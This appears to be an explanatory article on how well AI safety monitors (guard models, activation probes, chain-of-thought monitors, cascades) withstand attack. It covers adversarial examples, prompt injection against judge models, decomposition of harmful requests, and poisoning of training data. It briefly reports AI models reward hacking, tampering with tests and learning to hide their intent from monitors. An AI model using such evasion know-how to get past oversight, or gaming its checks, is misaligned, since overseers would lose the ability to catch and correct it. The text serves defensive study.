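# How well AI monitoring systems withstand attack

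## What is an AI monitor, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

An AI monitor is a system that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity and flags what looks harmful. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not been enough. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help when it should refuse. A monitor gives the developer another chance to catch the harmful request or the reply. It can also catch harmful behavior that the user didn't prompt, such as a coding agent tampering with the tests used to check its work.

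Most monitors are machine-learning systems, and they make mistakes that an attacker can look for. A monitor is robust to the extent that it keeps catching harmful cases while someone is trying to get them past it. This is a harder standard than accuracy on ordinary traffic, and a monitor can do far worse under attack than it does on ordinary traffic.

### What monitors read

The most familiar monitors read text. A guard model is a separate language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, usually against a fixed list of harms. *ProGuard* (2025) describes the general form, in which the model judges a query, and optionally the reply, under a predefined taxonomy and outputs a category if either is unsafe. The taxonomy for Llama Guard 3 Vision, reproduced in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), includes violent crimes, defamation, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. A fixed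 list leaves gaps, so *ProGuard* lets its model make up a category name when nothing on the list fits.

A text monitor can run before or after the model answers. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, separates input checks, which stop a request before the main model processes it, from output checks, which classify a reply either once it is finished or token by token (tokens are the word fragments a language model processes). A token-level check can cut a reply off partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange classifier, a variant from the AI developer Anthropic that checks the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless without the question.

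The older way to build a text monitor is to train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. The training doesn't include the written policy behind the labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so the classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy as an input along with the content, and reason about whether the content falls under it. A developer can then change the rules by editing a document. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

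A prompted classifier needs no special training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) append the user's text to a fixed detection prompt, give both to one of Google's Gemini models and read its answer. This works with any capable model, but it is expensive. A monitor about as capable as the model it monitors can double the cost of the service.

Probes are the cheap alternative. As a language model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, its activations, at every layer of the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers, which the model has computed anyway, and turns them into a score. The simplest is

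score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one token and one layer, w is an equally long list of weights and b is a constant. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1: a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 3 becomes about 0.95. In geometric terms w picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far the current activations lie along it.

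A prompt has many tokens, so a probe needs a way to combine their scores. The basic version in Kramár and colleagues averages w·h over the whole prompt before applying the sigmoid. A short harmful passage in a long harmless document may barely change that average, which is one reason they also built probes that use the highest-scoring token. Cunningham and colleagues score each token as the model generates its reply, so they can stop the reply midway. Probes also have uses beyond detecting misuse. Anthropic earlier proposed simple linear probes for catching a model that deceives its overseers, reasoning that it might be hard for such a model to keep all trace of the deception out of its activations.

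A second model can also monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI gave GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, a simple prompt and used it to monitor a reasoning model during training. GPT-4o flagged reward hacking, which means collecting a high reward without doing the task as intended. The chain of thought can reveal this kind of cheating even when the finished code looks fine.

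Human reviewers back up all of these monitors. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing intent. The reviewers mostly see what the automated systems flag, so they can correct false alarms far more easily than misses.

### What follows a flag

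A flag has no effect by itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available prompt classifier, explains that the classifier supplies a signal and the application determines the response.

A monitor can block a reply. Anthropic has a stricter tier of safeguards, called ASL-3, under which it runs real-time classifiers that intervene against a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also runs classifiers offline, after replies have been sent, to find jailbreaks that got through and learn what to repair.

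A monitor can also escalate a case. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. The system lets a prompt through if it scores below the lower threshold, flags it if it scores above the upper one, and has a language model decide if it scores in between. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' cascades, the first stage passes on roughly a tenth of traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal use, with layers numbered 0 to 3: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A human response follows the last layer.

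Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The company estimates that the whole monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

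For ordinary users, the last resort is action against the account. OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss a flag, send it for closer review or ban the user, who may appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible danger to others, the company notifies the police. The same monitor can be good enough for one response and far from good enough for another, because a mistaken escalation wastes a little computing time, while a mistaken police referral is serious for the person reported.

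### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most trained classifiers and probes produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the monitor raises a flag. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it doesn't flag. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the miss rate, so reducing both requires a better monitor.

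How far to raise the threshold for flagging depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor detects 90% of harmful exchanges with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day, on average, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000 harmless exchanges. Less than 1% of its flags are therefore correct.

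In general, if r is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

When r is one in 100,000, false positives far outnumber correct flags unless the false-positive rate, f, is very low. For even half the flags to be correct at 90% detection, f would have to fall to about nine in a million.

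The operator can get there by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more harmful exchanges. The table below shows this tradeoff for a hypothetical monitor whose raw scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless and one for harmful exchanges, spaced to match the example's rates of 90% and 0.1%.

| False-positive rate | Miss rate | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | False flags a day | Share of flags that are right |
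|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 98 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 26% | 74 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 46% | 54 | 100 | 35% |

Developers design around the trade-off between missed attacks and false positives, though real scores do not follow neat bell curves. Kramár and colleagues weight false positives most heavily when they pick a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. Its predecessor flagged 0.38%, a rate that they say limited its use. At 10 million exchanges a day, those rates would produce 5,000 and 38,000 flags.

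Cascades ease the problem because the first stage only escalates exchanges to the second. If it escalates a tenth of traffic, including nearly all the harmful exchanges, harm is nearly ten times as common in what the second stage reviews. But a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

Even so, developers misjudge how much users will tolerate. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, while continuing to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the original blocks were false positives, as the arithmetic suggests they may well have been, a developer can remove most of them and lose few correct ones. The 85% figure alone therefore doesn't show how much protection was lost.

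Harmful cases may be rarer still inside a company. Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, according to IT Brief UK, and about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity. Many of those came from red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to defeat the system to find its weaknesses. No real conversation set off an alert of the highest severity. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is somewhat reassuring, but it tests the miss rate only on misbehaviour that a person had already noticed.

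### Robustness as worst-case performance

All the rates so far are averages over whatever cases turn up, but an attacker chooses which cases to send. Someone whose request is blocked can reword and resend it, and needs only one version to score below the threshold.

Write τ for the threshold, and let [ ... ] equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. For a harmful case x, let V(x) be the set of all variants of x that keep the harm, including x itself. Then

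average miss rate = average over x of [score(x) ≤ τ]

worst-case miss rate = average over x of the maximum, over x′ in V(x), of [score(x′) ≤ τ]

The second line counts a harmful case as missed if any variant of it gets through. A monitor is robust when this worst-case miss rate is low. The rate can't be lower than the average miss rate, but it can be much higher. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of harmful prompts and each request has 20 variants. If misses are independent, the chance that the monitor catches all 20 is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so 64% of requests have at least one variant that gets through. With 100 variants, the figure is over 99%. In practice misses are not independent, since similar wordings tend to get similar scores. At the other extreme, a monitor might miss the same 5% of requests however they are phrased, and its worst-case miss rate would also be 5%. Both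 monitors have the same average accuracy, so average accuracy is a poor measure of robustness.

The condition that a variant must "keep the harm" matters because disguising a request often spoils the answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on a set of hard science questions, where Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of disguise that had got past an earlier monitor. A disguise that reduces the reply to nonsense does not belong in V(x), so measuring robustness requires a cutoff for which replies still count as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues count a reply as harmful if it satisfies at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's reply, and changing that cutoff would change the measured robustness.

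Developers often aim for a weaker standard, which is to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that work on most questions in a field. This is easier than ensuring that no attack works on any question. A monitor could meet the weaker standard even if an attacker could get past it on every question by working on each one separately. Cunningham and colleagues justify the focus on universal jailbreaks by calling them particularly concerning. The focus makes sense for weapons, since a project with many steps needs many answers, but it fits poorly where one answer is enough to cause the harm.

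The same definition can be applied to harmless cases. The worst-case false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that have at least one harmless variant scoring above the threshold. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* concerns attacks that make safe inputs look unsafe. Given the arithmetic above, an opponent who can manufacture false alarms could overwhelm the reviewers without hiding anything.

### Threat models and access

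The maximum in the definition assumes a perfect search. Real attackers have limited attempts and knowledge. A threat model specifies what they want, what they control and what they can see.

The most studied attacker is a user who wants to misuse the model. This user writes the prompts, reads the replies and can keep trying until they are banned. To succeed, they must get past the monitor, and the model must also agree to help and give a useful answer.

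A third party may instead attack the user through prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page, email or code file so that the model reads it and treats it as an instruction. The attacker usually cannot watch the conversation or learn whether a monitor flagged it, but can practice on their own account. The resulting action may also be one that users legitimately request every day, such as forwarding a file, which leaves a monitor that checks only for dangerous content with little evidence of an attack.

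The monitored model can also be the threat. OpenAI's automated investigators check the company's own models for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Such a model produces the text and activations that the monitor reads. Coverage matters as much as accuracy, because a monitor misses everything on the runs it doesn't cover, and before August 2026 OpenAI did not monitor every training run that used tools. The company extended its monitoring after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. By November the monitoring covered all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

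Training can defeat a monitor even when nobody intends it to. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning. Training then makes unflagged behaviour more common, including both honest work and misbehaviour that the monitor misses. OpenAI found that strong direct supervision of the chain of thought can teach models to hide their intent while they continue to misbehave. In this case, the search for x′ is the training process, which makes a very large number of tries.

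Opponents also differ in their access to the monitor. With white-box access, they have its weights and can calculate which changes to an input would lower its score. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and observe the response, which may be a score or only a refusal. Anyone can get white-box access to gpt-oss-safeguard or *HaloGuard 1.0* by downloading it, whereas outsiders usually have only black-box access to a company's private classifier. That protection may not last. In a report on its own safeguards, Anthropic expects their effectiveness to change as attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

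"White-box" and "black-box" can also describe the monitor's access to the model, which causes confusion. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* uses "white-box" this way, which makes a probe a white-box monitor and a guard model a black-box one. The attacker's access is separate from the monitor's, so an attacker with only black-box access may well face a white-box monitor.

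## Why do accurate classifiers fail against an opponent who adapts?

Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on labelled examples held back from training. This predicts future performance well as long as future inputs come from the same source. An opponent who adapts breaks that condition by choosing inputs in response to the classifier. Ordinary traffic also changes over time, but an adapting opponent moves towards the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Security researchers encountered this problem long before guard models existed.

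### Evasion before neural networks

In the 1990s, companies protected their networks with intrusion detection systems, which copied passing packets of data and searched them for patterns that matched known attacks. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that this design had a basic flaw. A packet's effect depends on how the receiving machine handles it, which the detector has to guess. The two machines may run different software or sit at different points on the network, so one may accept a packet that the other never processes. An attacker can exploit this difference to make the detector read one message while the target reads another. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found all four vulnerable to every class of attack they tried.

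Adding attack patterns would not have fixed this, because the detector was matching its patterns against the wrong message. The fix is to make the detector and the machine it protects read the same message, for example by rewriting ambiguous traffic into a standard form before it reaches either. A small guard model can have a similar problem if the more capable model it protects understands a language or encoding that the guard model reads badly. Probes largely avoid this problem because they read the protected model's activations.

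Spam filters had a different weakness. The common type, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight,

weight = log( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate mail) )

and flags a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. Words that are typical of legitimate mail have negative weights. A spammer can therefore leave the sales pitch alone and add innocent words until the total drops below the threshold. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, simulated a spammer who knows the weights and can add up to 20 words. Out of 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter still missed 408.

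Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's strategy by estimating how likely each message was to be disguised spam. Misses fell back to 93 against added words and to 164 against synonyms. But this filter was given the spammer's exact budget and strategy, and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. When both sides kept adapting, they never reached a stable outcome. The filter began treating the added words as signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. The filter then stopped treating those words as signs of spam, and spammers started using them again.

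Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on about half a million Hotmail messages and tested attacks that don't require knowing them. Adding random dictionary words backfired, probably because spammers had already been padding their messages with them. Adding words chosen using public word counts got half of the blocked spam through with 150 words or fewer. Attackers who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30 words to do the same.

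The more accurate of the two filters missed 31% less spam at the same false-positive rate, but it relied more heavily on a few words. Its most innocent-looking word alone could move a typical blocked message 63% of the way to getting through, compared with 13% for the other filter. Neither filter was clearly safer under attack. Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests, especially when recent messages counted for more. Keeping the weights secret is a weaker defence, because Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* gives efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier to evade it.

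### Many small changes add up

Slight changes to an input can fool neural networks, which some researchers had hoped would be harder to fool than word-counting filters. Groups led by Battista Biggio in 2013 and Christian Szegedy in 2014 altered images so slightly that a person would see the same picture, yet the network gave it a different label, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) recount in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a network labels correctly with 88% confidence. After an almost invisible change, the network labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

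The search for such a change is similar to training. Training calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights would affect its error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The attack makes the same calculation for each pixel and adjusts the image to increase the error. An attacker with white-box access can therefore run this search on any network that a developer can train.

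Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation for why such small changes work. Take a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the same form as the simplest probe, and change every feature by at most ε in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. With 1,000 features, weights of size 0.02 and a change of 0.1 to each feature, the fall is 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2. If the score was 1, a logistic classifier gave the input a 73% probability of being harmful. The score is now −1 and the probability 27%.

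Random changes of the same size barely move the score, because they mostly cancel out. Each one raises or lowers the score by 0.002, so 1,000 of them typically move it by a total of about 0.002 × √1,000, or 0.06. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of features, each starting from a probability of 73%.

| Features | Fall in score from chosen changes | Probability afterwards | Typical shift from random changes |
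|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 73% | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 69% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 27% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 20 | practically 0% | 0.2 |

In the table, the weights stay the same size as features are added. In practice they often shrink, which weakens the effect, but Goodfellow and colleagues still found it in a real classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range. The same attack made a small neural network misread 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training similar networks on randomly altered digits still left their error rate under attack between 86% and 90%. A developer who tests or trains a monitor on random typos and rewordings may therefore learn little about how it will handle ones that an attacker chooses.

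For deep networks, the linear account is at best incomplete. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the account were right, an image and its adversarial version should usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path between them crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. The account's arithmetic is still exact for a linear classifier, including a linear probe, but only if the attacker can set the features directly.

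### Why text is different

An attacker can't change a word by 1%, as they could a pixel's brightness. This hardly mattered against the old spam filters, because each word was a feature and adding the word switched the feature on. In a language model, replacing one word can change thousands of activations at once, both at that word and at later ones. Some of those changes will lower a probe's score and others will raise it, and the attacker can't pick only the helpful ones. A real attacker therefore usually couldn't achieve the drop of 2 in the worked example with equally small changes in activations.

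An attacker must also preserve the text's meaning, but the synonym attack on the 2004 filter still worked on most messages. Even a short request has about 95 trillion (5 to the 20th power) possible versions if 20 of its words each have four acceptable substitutes. An attacker can also add text, whereas most research on image attacks limits the total change.

In his talk, Carlini says that text may be easier to defend than images, because an image classifier takes in around a million continuous numbers, while a prompt might be a thousand words from a vocabulary of about 100,000. He worries more about how to evaluate the defences. For an image classifier, researchers can define an error mathematically and use gradients to search for inputs that cause it. Nobody has a formula that equals 1 exactly when a reply gives dangerous instructions, and gradients are harder to use on whole words. Carlini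 says he can judge an image defence within two days, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to do the same for a language model. A text monitor may therefore seem robust only because its testers didn't search well enough for its mistakes.

### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a competing explanation, which is that classifiers learn real patterns that happen to be fragile. Let f(x) be a feature, scaled to average zero, and let the label y be +1 or −1. Then

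usefulness = average over examples of y·f(x)

robust usefulness = average over examples of the minimum, over allowed changes δ, of y·f(x + δ)

A fragile feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but an attacker can change the input so that the feature predicts the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards features only for how well they predict labels on ordinary data, so a classifier learns fragile features along with sturdy ones.

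The researchers' main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the image imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to that class, then gave it that label. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships. A new network trained only on these images classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The new network could only have learned to recognise ships if the alterations carried information about what ships look like to a network.

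An attack built for one network often works on another because networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs, and those that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by attacks made for the original network.

The explanation has critics. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are truly useful, and Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, largely reconcile the two sides. They repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0%, but they also found adversarial examples that do not use fragile features. To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points. If an altered image also fools the copies,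 the attack has probably changed a feature that all the networks use. If it fools only the original, it relies on a quirk of that network, which they call a bug.

The share of attacks that exploit bugs in a single network depends on how much the attacker can change the image. When each pixel could move by 3/255 of its range, about 40% of successful attacks barely affected the copies, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Attacks that rely on these bugs are also easy to disrupt. Slight rotations, crops and colour shifts restored the correct label for 86% of the images that Crawford and colleagues designed to fool one network alone, while images from a standard attack kept their false label 95% of the time.

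The distinction between bugs and fragile features matters for repairing a monitor, if it carries over from images to text. Using several independently trained monitors, or one that also checks a reworded copy of the input, should catch many attacks that exploit bugs but will do much less against those that exploit fragile features. Suppose most harmful requests in the training data are blunt, while harmless ones tend to include a greeting and some background. Using bluntness as a feature then raises accuracy on held-back examples from the same source. Every monitor trained on that data is likely to learn this feature, and an attacker can discover it by practising on a monitor of their own.

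Fragile features are hard to remove from training data, and they re-emerged from a dataset that was supposed to exclude them. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 to keep mainly the features that a robust network used, and ordinary training on the result gave some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way correctly classified 42.2% of images under attacks of size 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. A network trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, classified 61.6% correctly at 8/255.

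### Why adding a detector did not solve the problem

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, from seven papers, meant to catch adversarial examples that a classifier would mislabel. They first tried each detector against an attack that ignored it and then, if it held up, against an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. None of the ten withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the detector.

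One detector was a network retrained with an extra class for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks from an attacker who didn't know about it. It caught none from an attacker who did know, and that attacker had to change the images only 10% more than before. Keeping the trained network secret hardly helped, because an attacker who trained a copy on different data of the same kind still succeeded 98% of the time.

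Another detector, a precursor of today's probes, used the classifier's inner layers to detect attacks. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade it, it caught 81% while also flagging 28% of ordinary images. An attack designed to evade the detector defeated it completely, with changes to the images that people still couldn't see.

These detectors had mostly learned what existing attacks looked like rather than what makes an input adversarial. A third detector worked on handwritten digits because the attacks left faint marks near the edges of images, where real digits are almost always blank. On colour photographs, which have no blank border, that difference disappeared. Detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst. A classifier and a detector together form a larger classifier, and the attacker needs an input that fools both. Adding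 the detector helps only if fooling both is much harder than fooling the classifier alone.

The most successful detector switched off random parts of the network and flagged images whose label kept changing. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples. They traced the failure to their search method, rebuilt it and succeeded 98% of the time. On colour photographs, the new attack needed changes about five times as large as on an undefended network, so the randomness did make the attack harder, although a person still couldn't see the changes. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a much stronger defence.

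### What has changed since

Researchers continued to break published defences. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes breaking one from a leading security conference by changing a single character, a sign, in its test code. The original attack had moved images in the wrong direction, which raised the classifier's accuracy. With the sign reversed, accuracy under attack fell from 92% to 5%. Carlini counts more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples over ten years, with very limited progress, and the best results on CIFAR-10 had levelled off over the last four years. Language-model defences have done no better. In 2025, determined testers got past twelve published ones.

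But image researchers studied a harder problem than most operators of AI monitors face. They assumed an attacker who could read the whole model, alter every pixel and make unlimited attempts. The operator of a private guard model can hide its weights, ban accounts that are repeatedly flagged and retrain the model on any attacks discovered. Someone who disguises a question to get past a monitor also needs more than the wrong label that is enough to fool an image classifier. They still need a useful answer, which the disguise often spoils.

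A guard model built on a modern language model can classify a whole conversation by its meaning, so a synonym or a few friendly words should affect it far less than they affected a 2004 spam filter. But attackers can also use language models to write and revise thousands of fluent variants of a request, without access to the monitor's gradients.

Carlini advises people working on AI safety to choose a problem that does not contain the adversarial-example problem as a special case. Labelling every possible input correctly does contain it. A monitor may avoid the problem if it only has to make misuse slow, expensive and likely to attract a reviewer's attention, because the attacker then has to evade detection many times in a row and may lose the account after a few failures.

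## In what ways can a monitor be made to fail?

An attacker can defeat a monitor by finding an input that a classifier mislabels, or by exploiting what the monitor reads, the data it learned from, or the people who check its flags. Some of these attacks let harm through directly, while others produce false alarms, which can let harm through later if the operator responds by loosening the monitor.

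### Missing context and weaker understanding

A reply may look harmless without the question that prompted it, which is why Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both together. Agents are harder to monitor because their transcripts also contain web pages, emails and the output of software tools. A monitor that reads only the user's messages will miss an instruction in any of these.

A monitor that reads the whole transcript can still miss an attack if it judges the content of the conversation instead of the agent's actions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of an agent at work. In some transcripts, a third party had planted an instruction in a tool's output. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one,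 so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the planted instructions, monitors that judged actions reached 0.99, while those that judged content got 0.52.

The design of the test explains much of this gap. The harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions, but the agent refused to follow them. The text reaching the agent therefore looked similar in both groups, and only the agent's behaviour differed. An operator who wants to know about failed attacks would want both groups flagged, but a monitor used to decide whether to stop an agent needs to judge what the agent does.

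Pramod and colleagues cite evidence that monitors often do better when they are given less context. In one of their set-ups, a model quotes passages from the transcript and a second model scores only the quotes.

A monitor can also fail when it has the right text but is not capable enough to interpret it. A small guard model may be unable to follow a technical subject that the protected model handles easily. A more capable monitor fixes this but costs more. No monitor can make up for missing evidence, and evidence may disappear when a developer penalises a model for reasoning that a monitor flags.

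### Instructions inside the text being judged

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of language models that evaluate other material, explains that a prompted monitor receives its instructions and scoring criteria as text. The material to be judged arrives in the same stream of tokens. If that material contains an instruction, the monitor may follow it, and *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) traces this to the same mechanism that lets language models follow instructions at all. The attacker then doesn't need to disguise the harm, because the monitor is no longer judging the material by its scoring criteria.

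A linear probe has no instructions to override, since it applies the same formula to any text. A guard model trained to output only a label should be harder to redirect than a chat model with a prompt, but it may still be possible to redirect because it is a language model.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests two kinds of defense that leave the judging model unchanged. Detectors can block suspicious material, such as text with statistically improbable wording, before the judge reads it. Developers can also change the prompt by putting markers around the material being judged.

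Another option is to train the model to ignore instructions in the material it processes. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that writes training examples for a monitor. In this role, Google's Gemini models followed planted instructions, but Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, ignored them. The instructions were fixed and handwritten, though, and other researchers have got past SecAlign with stronger attacks.

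### Harm split across requests

Many harmful projects consist of tasks that are harmless on their own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a chatbot to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same help, so a monitor that reads one request at a time can't tell the two kinds of applicant apart at any threshold.

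Researchers wrote 50 biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse and weak models tend to get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak, unguarded model split each question into innocent-looking parts, sent those to GPT-5 and combined the answers, it got 50.6% right.

The guard model Llama Guard 3 was barely better than guessing at picking out these parts, with an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76. The harmless prompts were also parts of biology questions, which made the test harder than spotting the same requests among ordinary traffic.

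The fix is to keep a record of each user's requests. A record of only the latest requests can fail, because innocent requests can push the harmful ones out. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's greater gain suggests that recognizing harm spread across several prompts takes a capable monitor.

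Innocent requests still weaken this defence. Suppose 5% of a user's harmless prompts look more suspicious than the harmful parts. Among 400 prompts, about 20 harmless ones will rank above the harmful parts, leaving ten places in the record. Among 2,000 prompts, about 100 will rank above them, so the harmful parts won't appear in the record. A longer record would help, but the monitor would have more to read and more innocent material to misinterpret.

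A monitor can also fail by flagging harm too early or too late. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely if it fell between the agent's first harmful step and the action that completed the harmful goal. An earlier flag interrupts innocent work, and a later one can't recall data already sent. Monitors that judged actions had an AUC of 0.95 on split-up tasks, yet every set-up was poor at flagging those tasks at the right time. The test also allowed false positives on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, a hundred times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues set for several of their classifiers. The AUC is therefore a poor guide to how often such a monitor would stop the harm in practice.

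All of this requires the developer to store conversations and link them to a person. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough. Starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic kept data for 30 days. Many businesses had been using zero data retention, under which the developer analyses prompts and replies and then discards them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models under the new rule because storing proprietary data conflicted with their privacy obligations.

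Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, is Anthropic's attempt at a compromise. Customers can store their prompts and replies in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for patterns such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberweapons. When they find one, they send the customer's security team a report called a Safety Case. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that the report contains no prompts or replies, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations. OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

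This design suits cases where a company's employee or agent misbehaves, or where a criminal has stolen the company's credentials. It offers less protection if the company itself is misusing the model, because the flag goes to the company. Someone who divides a task between accounts at two companies may also be harder to catch if each company's data is stored separately. Anthropic gives no detection or false-positive rates in its announcement, so it is hard to say how much safety the compromise preserves.

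### Poisoned training data

Developers retrain monitors as attacks change, and some of the new training examples come from attackers. Spam filters had this problem first. Suppose "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. A naive Bayes filter gives the word a weight of log(0.01/0.10), or −2.3, which counts strongly in a message's favour. If spammers pad their messages until 20% of spam contains the word, retraining changes the weight to log(0.20/0.10), or +0.7, and the word then counts against legitimate mail that contains it.

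In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. In one test, the share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%.

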